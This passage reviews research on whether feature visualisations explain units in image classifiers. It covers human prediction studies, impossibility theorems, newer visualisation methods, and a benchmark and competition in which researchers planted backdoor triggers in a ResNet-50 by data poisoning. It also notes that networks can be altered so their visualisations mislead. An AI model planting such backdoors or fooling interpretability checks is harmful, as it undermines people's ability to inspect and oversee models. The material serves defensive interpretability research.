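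One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as examples because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That aim is reasonable for a network in ordinary use, but the test does not measure responses to triggers that no photograph contains.

### Covering part of a photograph

If visualisations show what causes a unit to activate, as Olah and colleagues argue, people who have seen them should be able to predict how changing an image affects the unit's activation. In the 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each. In both copies, they covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in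 the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

The study used 18 InceptionV1 units and five conditions, with 50 participants in each. Participants were about 67% accurate after seeing visualisations and 60% accurate without examples. Guessing would again give 50%. Accuracy was 66–67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Visualisations helped a little, but no more than these alternatives.

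Much of the participants' accuracy was achievable without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

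This is good evidence that visualisations give people no special insight into causes, at least for this task. The pictures may still contain causal information that participants failed to use. The square was also large enough to cover several features at once, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

### Nine networks of different sizes and ages

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the first task with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine image classifiers. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

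After seeing photographs, participants scored about 80% for every network, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. The team also compared photographs with visualisations for seven networks, and photographs helped more for all seven. They left out vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to visualise their units. Visualisations worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more.

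The team's method of making the visualisations limited what the images could reveal about secondary behaviour. For each unit, an automatic search chose the highest weight for the diversity term at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This avoids many unrelated patterns, but it also rules out any second response weaker than the response to the best photograph.

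Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy when they saw visualisations. Their more confident answers were more often right for at most two networks, compared with almost all networks when they saw photographs.

### Test images that are less extreme

These scores all come from test photographs that activate the unit either very strongly or very weakly. In the nine-network study, the strongly activating photographs ranked between 181st and 200th out of about 1.28 million. Someone who had only seen a picture of a curve could answer every question about the first toy unit correctly without learning about its response to green texture.

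Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried less extreme test photographs for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained to match images with text. They took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations and from the corresponding low percentiles, but kept the examples as extreme as before. When the examples were photographs, accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and was lower still at the 95th and 85th. When the examples were visualisations, accuracy fell close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the team did not test them at the 95th or 85th.

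An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so it is far from the middle of the spectrum. For these two networks, visualisations hardly helped people predict a unit's response outside the top 1%. A high score for a unit in the easy version also did not guarantee a high score in the harder ones.

The team considered whether the harder test was unfair. If strong and moderate activations formed separate peaks in a unit's distribution, the examples and the test images might show different behaviours. The distributions they checked had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they expected similar behaviour throughout. But a unit can respond to different kinds of image without having separate peaks, as may be true of the ResNet-50 unit that responds to snow at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from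 secondary behaviours and some from fainter or more cluttered versions of the main pattern, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

Showing people examples from lower in a unit's activation range might help them predict its response, as it helped the language model that Gu and colleagues tested on a similar task. The Tübingen experiments did not test this.

Even test images drawn at random would reveal little about rare responses. Suppose a unit's second response decides the answer for one pair of photographs in 100. Someone who knows only the main response would guess on that pair and score 99.5% on average, compared with 100% for someone who knows both. The nine-network study collected about 30 answers per unit in each condition, which gives a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points when accuracy is 80%, far too large to detect a half-point difference. Planting a trigger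 and asking people to identify it is a more direct test.

### Right answers without understanding the unit

Participants can also succeed by elimination, because if one photograph resembles the weakly activating examples, the other is probably correct. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, above the 50% expected if participants had relied only on the strongly activating examples.

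ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, so ResNet-50 looked easier to understand, but the vision transformer is further above its own baseline. Raw scores are therefore unreliable for comparing networks. Answering by elimination isn't entirely a flaw, though, because the weakly activating examples may show what suppresses a unit. People who use them learn something about the unit, even if it isn't what the strongly activating examples were meant to show.

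An automated version of the task suggests that resemblance between pictures explains much of people's success. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each test photograph q, it calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating examples

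The program's probability of choosing correctly is then

p = σ(α · [Δ(strong photograph) − Δ(weak photograph)])

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is a constant that controls how confident the program is. For example, the strong photograph might have similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the weak one 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so p is above 50%.

With photographs as examples, the program's scores for individual units correlated with human scores at 0.80. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. In a new experiment with 236 people, units that the program had rated as hard were also hard for people. With visualisations as examples, the program's average scores for whole networks correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

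The program compares pictures without representing what the unit computes. Its scores closely follow human scores, so people could also score highly without understanding the unit. Visual similarity may also help explain why photographs do better, since they look more like other photographs.

Automation allowed the scoring of more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Using human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. InceptionV1 had the highest average score, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. In a small exploratory test, features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better overall than the original units. As in the original task, most of these scores are based on extreme photographs.

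### Are visualisations still useful for forming hypotheses?

Defenders of feature visualisation can point out that people scored well above chance in the first task, even with a single picture. Participants in the occlusion study spent only about 4 to 9 seconds per question, whereas the team that studied curve detectors spent months following up what the visualisations suggested. On this view, a visualisation only has to suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test with other methods. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which proves a theorem about the limits of visualisation, accepts that people's predictions can be right for particular units.

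Sceptics can reply that photographs are also a source of hypotheses, and a better one by these measures. Adding visualisations to photographs didn't help in the occlusion study either, though that comparison is limited because participants saw nine images in each condition, so the mixed set contained fewer photographs. None of the experiments asked people to propose a hypothesis and then test it. They therefore count against relying on visualisations alone, but provide less evidence about using them as one of several tools. A hypothesis may also leave out a unit's secondary behaviour, and further tests of the main response won't necessarily reveal it.

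### Newer visualisations and newer tasks

Most of the evidence concerns the 2017 visualisation method, and later methods may do better. Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies, one of their own design and one based on the established protocol, and report that VITAL was easier to interpret than earlier visualisation methods. In a separate occlusion test, 191 people were recruited to evaluate the 2023 method that holds the strength of each wave constant. The test compared that method's images with those of the 2017 method and with no images, but not with photographs.

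Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate visualisations of 100 sparse autoencoder features without telling them which method had produced each image. Their own method, EnergyDPS, received the highest scores for showing a clear shared concept. These scores did not measure completeness, so four clear pictures of a unit's main response would score well even if they omitted a weaker response.

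Automated ratings of a unit's example images also have this limit, because they can detect a second meaning only if the examples include it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces such ratings for how clear and how polysemantic the examples look, and checks them against the judgements of more than 218 people.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants either click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph or describe the feature in words. Neither task lets participants answer by eliminating a second photograph. The study covered sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Every participant saw a visualisation together with nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, so the results do not show how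 much the visualisation contributed.

On a scale where chance is 50, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their independent descriptions agreed less than those for any other network. Each feature was among the three that most influenced the classifier's decision on a sampled photograph, and the team excluded very common features. The results are therefore relevant to ordinary decisions, but the test would be unlikely to include a feature that matters only when a rare trigger is present.

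## InceptionV1's output units: a sanity check and an impossibility theorem

The last layer of InceptionV1 has one output unit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Training makes each unit respond to its own category, so researchers know in advance what it should detect, which they don't for a unit such as 4e:55. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether feature visualisations activate output units by the same route through the network as photographs do. They also proved that the inputs that activate a unit most and least guarantee almost nothing about its other responses.

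### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

Suppose a photograph of a cat activates units for paws, whiskers and fur in the middle layers, and these activate the output unit for cats. A visualisation might activate the same output unit through quite different middle units. It would then show something the output unit responds to, but not how the network recognises cats in photographs. The sanity check looks for such differences as follows:

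1. Make feature visualisations for an output unit, in this case with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.
2. Run a visualisation and a photograph of the unit's category through the network, and record all the activations in each layer.
3. For each layer, calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of activations. This compares the order of the activations, not their sizes. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two are unrelated.
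4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from one category, and for pairs from different categories.
5. Rescale the result so that 0 means as similar as photographs from different categories, and 1 means as similar as photographs from the same category:

scaled similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

For example, two cat photographs might have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a cat and the cat visualisation 0.32. The scaled similarity is then 0.1.

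The team chose ten categories at random and made ten visualisations for each. InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and comparing every pair of photographs in the validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared a sample.

The scaled similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two-thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a cat photograph was no more similar to a cat visualisation than to a photograph of a flower or a pizza. Similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

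A low score in the earliest layers is not a serious problem, because a useful visualisation could have unusual colours or edges. A low score in the middle layers matters more, because units there respond to more complex patterns that photographs of one category should share. The rise near the end is weak evidence that the routes converge, because the optimisation maximises the output unit directly, so activations in the layers just before it have to become somewhat similar.

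Unfamiliar subject matter is not enough to explain why the network processes visualisations differently. The team repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which, NINCO, contains only objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object in these datasets were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. However, visualisations may differ from ordinary photographs much more than NINCO's images do.

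The check may exaggerate the difference somewhat because it compares activations position by position, across 802,816 values in the largest layer. Visualisations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, whereas photographs often have one main subject, so the correlation could be low even if the same units were active in different places.

A visualisation can pass the check without being a good explanation. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. A visualisation could also pass if it showed a unit's main response and omitted a second one. If a visualisation fails the check, it may be activating the unit in a way that works for optimised inputs but rarely occurs with photographs, which is itself a conditional behaviour.

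*Don't trust your eyes* reports that people can alter a network so that its visualisations show unrelated images while the network behaves normally on natural images. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) later confirmed this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* and proposed a defence.

### What the extremes of a function guarantee

The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* concern a more general limit, which would remain even if optimisation always found the true maximum. Let f(x) be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an input x made up of d numbers that also lie between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation method supplies four things:

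Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The first two are the arg min and arg max, the inputs with the lowest and highest activation. The other two are the activations at those inputs. This is more information than researchers usually have, because in practice optimisation only approximates the maximum, and researchers often don't compute the minimum.

A decoder D is any rule, such as a formula or a person's judgement, that turns these four items into a predicted activation for every possible input. Its error, written ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest gap between the predicted and real activations over all inputs.

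Proposition 1 states that there is a decoder whose error is never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

This decoder always predicts the halfway value, without using the images. If activations range from 0 to 1, its prediction of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee anything better for several broad classes of function, including neural networks. For any decoder D and any function f in such a class, the class contains another function f′ with the same extremes, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

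‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of deciding whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For any decoder and any non-constant f, there is again a function f′ with the same extremes for which the decoder gives the wrong answer on at least one input.

The table combines these theorems with the team's results for other classes. "Value" covers exact predictions and predictions within a chosen margin of error.

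| Assumption about the function | Value predictable? | Closer to maximum or minimum predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Neural network | No | No |
| Neural network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| Changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| Made up of straight pieces | No | No |
| Never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| Convex (never bends downwards) | No | No |
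| Weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| Straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no decoder works for every function in the class, though one may work for particular functions. For convex functions, the team proved a weaker limit of a quarter of the range instead of half.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Let x be a single number between 0 and 1, such as the contrast of a curve, and consider two units:

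f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| x | f₁(x) | f₂(x) | Halfway prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while f₂ climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a decoder receives the same information about each and must make the same prediction for both. If it predicts p at x = 0.5, its error is p for f₁ and 1 − p for f₂, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. Each function also reaches one of its extremes at other values of x, but tilting the flat parts very slightly would remove these ties and barely change anything else.

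A visualisation would show a high-contrast curve for both units, so it would not reveal that the first does not respond to faint curves while the second responds to them fully.

Even a plain weighted sum can hide how much each input matters. Suppose an image has two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and two units compute

g₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

g₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

g₁ and g₂ both reach 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both reach 0 when the colours are swapped. But if both pixels are white, g₁ is 0.9 and g₂ is 0.1. The team notes that regularisation could help with weighted sums. For example, if a penalty limited the total change to the image, the optimisation would mostly change the pixel with the larger weight, which would reveal the difference between the two functions.

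### Does the worst case apply to trained networks?

The theorems define failure strictly, so a decoder that is accurate on every photograph still fails if its prediction is far off for a single artificial image. The team says similar results hold for averaged errors, but with constants that depend on the number of input values. An image has about 150,000 of these, so the limits on average error could be much weaker.

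The proof for trained networks also relies on data chosen so that a function like f₁ or f₂ is the best possible fit. It shows that some dataset would produce each function, but not that training on ImageNet would produce both.

The team replies that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily learn. This makes the theorems hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity, but how often training produces such functions is still unknown.

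The theorems are compatible with the finding that people predict some units' responses better than chance, because people's expectations may happen to suit the units that training usually produces. The team points out that anyone who predicts some functions well must predict others with the same extremes badly, and that there is no known way to tell in advance which functions are which. This matters in practice only if trained networks contain both kinds of function.

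The theory also suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and the team tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People had been better at predicting the responses of units with straighter paths, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their accuracy. But this held only for the first few steps, and a measure of how straight the whole path was had no relation to accuracy (0.02). The team calls the evidence preliminary.

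The impossibility results also apply to dataset examples, because two functions can share their ten highest peaks and still differ greatly elsewhere, even close to those peaks. The theorems therefore cannot explain why people predict responses better from photographs than from visualisations. The sanity check may explain this, since photographs activate a unit through the same path in the network as other photographs do.

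The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a visualisation can be trusted, so a researcher needs further evidence about the particular network, such as its weights or its responses to other inputs. The risk of an accidental second response depends mainly on how often training produces one. The worst case is more realistic for a backdoor, because an attacker chooses the behaviour and can try to make it hard to find.

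### Using visualisations to explore

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise researchers to always combine it with other methods, including dataset examples, and to run the sanity check on any new visualisation method. They add that the combination may still be unreliable, because other researchers have shown that people can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

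This advice is partly a return to the method's original aims. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and called it one building block to use with other tools. The newer work adds evidence that a visualisation can mislead even about a unit's main response. For the longer term, the team suggests designing networks with a simpler structure or moving away from activation maximisation.

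### Keeping visualisations closer to natural images

Several methods try to make visualisations look more like natural images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* found that ordinary visualisations of a vision transformer contained far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs do. Its method, MACO, optimises only the positions of the waves that make up an image and sets their strengths to the average for natural images.

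They made 500 visualisations of output units for each of three networks and ran six other classifiers on them. For ResNetV2, these classifiers assigned 82–97% of MACO's images to the intended category, compared with 20–64% for the 2017 method. In an occlusion test with 174 participants, people made better predictions with MACO's images than with the 2017 method's images, which were not significantly more helpful than no images.

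When MACO's developers removed its random cropping and noise, the output unit's activation rose from about 5 to 12, but the images moved further from real photographs of the category. They caution that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations, and that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue that the network relies on.

Görgün and colleagues obtained much less favourable results for MACO. When images were generated from ResNet-50, that network assigned only 29% of MACO's images to the intended category, compared with 21% for the 2017 method and 99.9% for their own method, VITAL. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised 13% of MACO's images, 67% of VITAL's and 69% of real photographs. The networks and settings differed from those in MACO's own evaluation, so the results are not directly comparable.

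VITAL's images are clearly more recognisable. But for an output unit, VITAL copies the internal statistics of randomly chosen photographs of the category. This is close to what the path-similarity check measures, so a good score on the check would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't use those statistics.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. It maximises

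f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h gives the activations of an earlier layer, and λ controls how closely they must match those of the original photograph. The developers applied a version of the path-similarity check. Ordinary visualisations failed again, while the new images were more similar to photographs of the category than those photographs were to each other. With λ at zero, the advantage largely disappeared. When λ was very high, similarity stayed high in the early layers but fell in later ones.

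The images can mislead even with a good score on this check. When the developers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the "school bus" unit, the result suggested that the iguana had bus-like features, although the photograph strongly inhibited that unit. They therefore recommend masking the image to show only the areas that contributed to the original response.

Starting from different photographs may help reveal secondary behaviour. The developers tested people on photographs that strongly activated a unit but differed from its most activating examples. When asked to predict which of two related images would activate the unit, participants were right 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated photograph, 55.9% after seeing the usual examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The gain is small, and a researcher must first have a photograph that produces the unusual response.

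Generative models can make more realistic images. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Vis-Lens, which arranges image descriptions around two centres, one for high activation and one for low. It moves a description towards one of these centres, then generates an image from it. They compared Vis-Lens with an earlier method on seven regions of human visual cortex, using a model to predict each region's activity. Vis-Lens produced more realistic images and lowered predicted activity more than the earlier method in all seven regions, but raised it more in only three. Using a single centre for high activation may also blend different kinds of image that activate the same region.

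The method of Zhou and colleagues samples many images instead of searching for one maximum. Let p be the distribution of natural images, s(x) the activation of a unit or feature, and q the distribution of images used to explain it. They choose the q that stays closest to p while keeping the average activation at or above a target m:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. The solution is

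q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where a higher target requires a larger β. In practice, their program, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the program also nudges the image in the direction that raises the activation.

The first toy unit, which activates at 10 for a curve and 4 for a green texture, shows how this differs from maximisation. Suppose 1% of natural patches contain only the curve, 9% only the green texture and 90% neither.

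| Patch | Activation | Share in p | Share in q, β = 0.5 | Share in q, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 10 | 1% | 48.7% | 97.4% |
| Green texture | 4 | 9% | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| Neither | 0 | 90% | 29.5% | 0.4% |

About a fifth of the samples at the lower β show the secondary response, which ordinary maximisation would omit. The response nearly disappears at the higher β, so someone looking at only four samples, as in the team's study, would probably miss it.

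In the blind ratings mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which controls an image generator through text prompts. They used features from the vision model DINOv3 and adjusted each method to reach similar activations. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 for clarity, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. EnergyDPS also scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality, though its lead over DiffExplainer on one of them was very small (6.78 against 6.75).

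Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. If the image model p gives an input zero probability, q does too, whatever the value of β. EnergyDPS therefore cannot reveal a trigger that its image model never produces, however strongly that trigger activates the unit.

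## Twelve backdoors planted in an image classifier

A failed search for a rare second function in a unit such as 3b:379 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows for certain whether the unit has one. If researchers plant the hidden behaviour themselves, they can check whether a method finds it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then tested whether images made by various interpretability tools helped people recognise the triggers.

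### Patches, styles and natural objects

The team planted the backdoors by data poisoning, which means tampering with a network's training data. They altered or relabelled a few of the ImageNet photographs, then trained the network for two more passes through the dataset. Each trigger makes the network choose one wrong category, called the target class, which the team picked at random. There are four triggers of each type.

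| Type | Example | Change to the training images | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | Paste in a small picture and change the label | 92–98% |
| Style | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | Redraw the whole image in a new style and change the label | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | Change only the label | 31–43% |

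The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Its output unit for cicadas now also responded to forks, a secondary behaviour that the team knew about.

Half of the patch and style triggers work only on images of one category. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an "orangutan". To teach the network this condition, the team also added the star to images of other categories without changing their labels. The gate in the toy unit likewise needed two patterns at once.

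For the natural triggers, the team used an object detector to find photographs that already contained the trigger object. Casper said on Filan's AXRP podcast that the network learned these triggers less reliably because the detector made mistakes and the objects varied in shape and position. Casper and colleagues consider natural triggers the most realistic type because they resemble associations that arise in ordinary training. For instance, a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs learns to associate forks with food.

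### The limits of tools that need a dataset

Casper and colleagues argue that a tool that relies on a dataset can only describe how a network behaves on the data in it. If the dataset contains images with a trigger, a user could simply look at how the network classifies them. Synthesis methods build their own inputs, so in principle they can produce a trigger that no dataset contains.

This argument is weaker for natural triggers. The team relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each natural trigger. At that rate, the 50,000 validation photographs would include about 33 with a clear fork, and the network would classify about ten of them as cicadas. Someone who looked through the photographs classified as cicadas might well notice the forks.

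Synthesis can also depend on data. Casper told Filan that the better methods tend to use image generators trained on photographs, and that such a generator may not reveal unusual triggers much better than the photographs themselves do.

The team tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the patch triggers. They measured the correlation between each method's map of important pixels and the true location of the patch. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a map that highlighted only the eyes of an emoji patch would score poorly even if the network relied on the eyes alone.

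An earlier test had a similar result. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) applied seven explanation methods to 36 networks with planted triggers, and six of the methods failed to highlight the whole trigger.

### Nine ways to synthesise a trigger

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. They always started from the target class, for example by searching for what, other than a real cicada, makes the network classify an image as a cicada. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the team kept the ten that best met that method's objective.

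Four of the methods were versions of feature visualisation. Two maximised the output unit for the target class, and two maximised units in the layer before it. To choose the units in that earlier layer, the team doubled each unit's activation in turn on validation photographs and picked the ten that most raised the target output. In each pair, one version used the Fourier parameterisation and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes a colour for each position in the image. With a CPPN, gradient ascent adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels.

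The other methods look for something that changes the classification of an existing image:

- TABOR uses trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for a small input change that produces the backdoor's effect.
- The adversarial patch method optimises the pixels of a patch while pasting it at random positions into many photographs.
- Robust feature-level adversaries, from *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, 2022), are patches made by an image generator. The program adjusts the generator's internal activations until the patch causes the wrong classification.
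- A new variant retrains the generator itself, so that it can quickly produce many different patches.
- SNAFUE, also new, replaces synthetic patches with real ones. It searches 265,457 natural images for those that activate the classifier's penultimate layer in a similar way, drops any that look like the target class to the network, and keeps the ten that work best.

SNAFUE therefore still needs a collection of images that includes something like the trigger. Even when the team added the four true patches to the collection, SNAFUE returned the correct patch among its top ten results in only two cases.

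Filan questioned whether synthesis should be expected to find a trigger. If most images that a network labels "dog" show dogs, and a few show a planted grinning face, then maximising the "dog" output should produce an image of a dog. The same problem arose with the first toy unit, whose visualisation showed no green. Casper agreed that such searches are not exhaustive and could miss the most insidious failures, but considered it a real advantage that they do not depend on a dataset.

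The benchmark's natural triggers were common within their target classes, however. One image in 1,500 is about 850 training photographs, and a category has only about 1,300 of its own. Forks therefore made up about 40% of the images labelled "cicada" during the extra training, so it is less surprising that a search for "cicada" could produce a fork.

### How often people recognised the triggers

The team recruited 1,000 English-speaking adults who were paid online workers. Each participant saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and chose which of eight options the images resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table averages the success rates that Casper and colleagues report for each trigger.

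| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Output unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Output unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
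| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Feature visualisation can reveal a backdoor, at least when the target class is known. When a CPPN was used to generate images of the output unit, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 83% the fork, but only 4% identified a donut and 1% a strawberry patch. With the Fourier parameterisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used, people did no better than chance overall, even though the program was maximising the same output units. Whether people can spot a trigger therefore depends heavily on how the program represents the image, and a visualisation that shows no trigger is weak evidence that there isn't one.

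Visualising inner units was less helpful than visualising the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that pictures of single units introduce distracting features. Some of the inner-unit optimisations failed and returned plain grey images, so the scores partly reflect software problems.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate or understate how much an image reveals. TABOR's images looked almost like noise, yet 45% of people chose the jellybean style, perhaps because noise looks more like jellybeans than the alternatives do. Only 1% recognised the fork from the retrained generator's images. Casper told Filan that these showed something like a pile of spaghetti in front of stripes, and that most people answered "bowl", whereas someone used to such images might have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork. The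 participants were not told how the methods work, so experts might do better.

The team also tried replacing people with CLIP, which compared the synthesised images with the eight options. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods. People were more accurate and more consistent.

### Style triggers and combinations of methods

No method reliably revealed the style triggers, even though these worked as often as the patches did. The natural triggers had much weaker effects, but they were the easiest type for people to recognise with the three methods that worked best on them. The strength of a trigger's effect is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to find. Styles were probably hard to find partly because several methods search for a patch, whereas a style covers the whole image. But feature visualisation fills the whole image and also failed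 to reveal styles reliably, so this can't be the full explanation.

Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest average success rate, 49%, but this was not significantly better than the 47% for the best single method. For the eight patch and natural triggers, people who saw all nine sets of images were right 70% of the time on average. They would have been right 89% of the time if they had seen only the most successful method for each trigger, so the images contained more information than people extracted from them. The team still recommends using several tools, because it is hard to predict which will work on a given trigger.

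### The 2024 competition and its secret triggers

The network also contained four natural triggers that the team kept secret. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* invited researchers to beat the 49% record on the original twelve and to identify the four secret triggers by any means. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results.

| Entry | Rank on the original twelve | Secret triggers identified |
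|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, a new record | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Not ranked | 1 of 4 |

The four secret triggers were a spoon, which made the network label an image "lawn mower"; a carrot ("drum"); a chair ("coho salmon"); and a potted plant ("punching bag"). They worked on only 18–40% of images. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how entrants searched for them.

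RFLA-Gen2 builds on the method that retrains an image generator. It penalises patches that resemble the target class, which addresses Filan's objection. It also looks for categories that the tampered network confuses with the target but an untampered network does not. FEUD optimises a patch with a similar penalty, has CLIP describe it, then uses a diffusion model to turn the patch and the description into a clearer picture. FEUD's captions could be right or badly wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the code page for FEUD, lists a caption about a fork on a plate for the fork trigger, but "someone holding a blue and green object" for the apple trigger.

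TextCAVs tests words and doesn't synthesise images at all. A small trained layer converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction v in the network's activations. The network's sensitivity to that word is then

S = v · ∂f/∂h

where h is the activations of a layer and f is the score for the target class. S estimates how much the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the word's direction. The program compares S with its value in an untampered network. For "lawn mower", S might be 0.9 for "grass" in both networks, but 0.7 for "spoon" in the tampered network and 0.1 in the other. The difference is then 0 for "grass" and 0.6 for "spoon", so "spoon" is the suspect. This can succeed only if someone puts the right word on the list.

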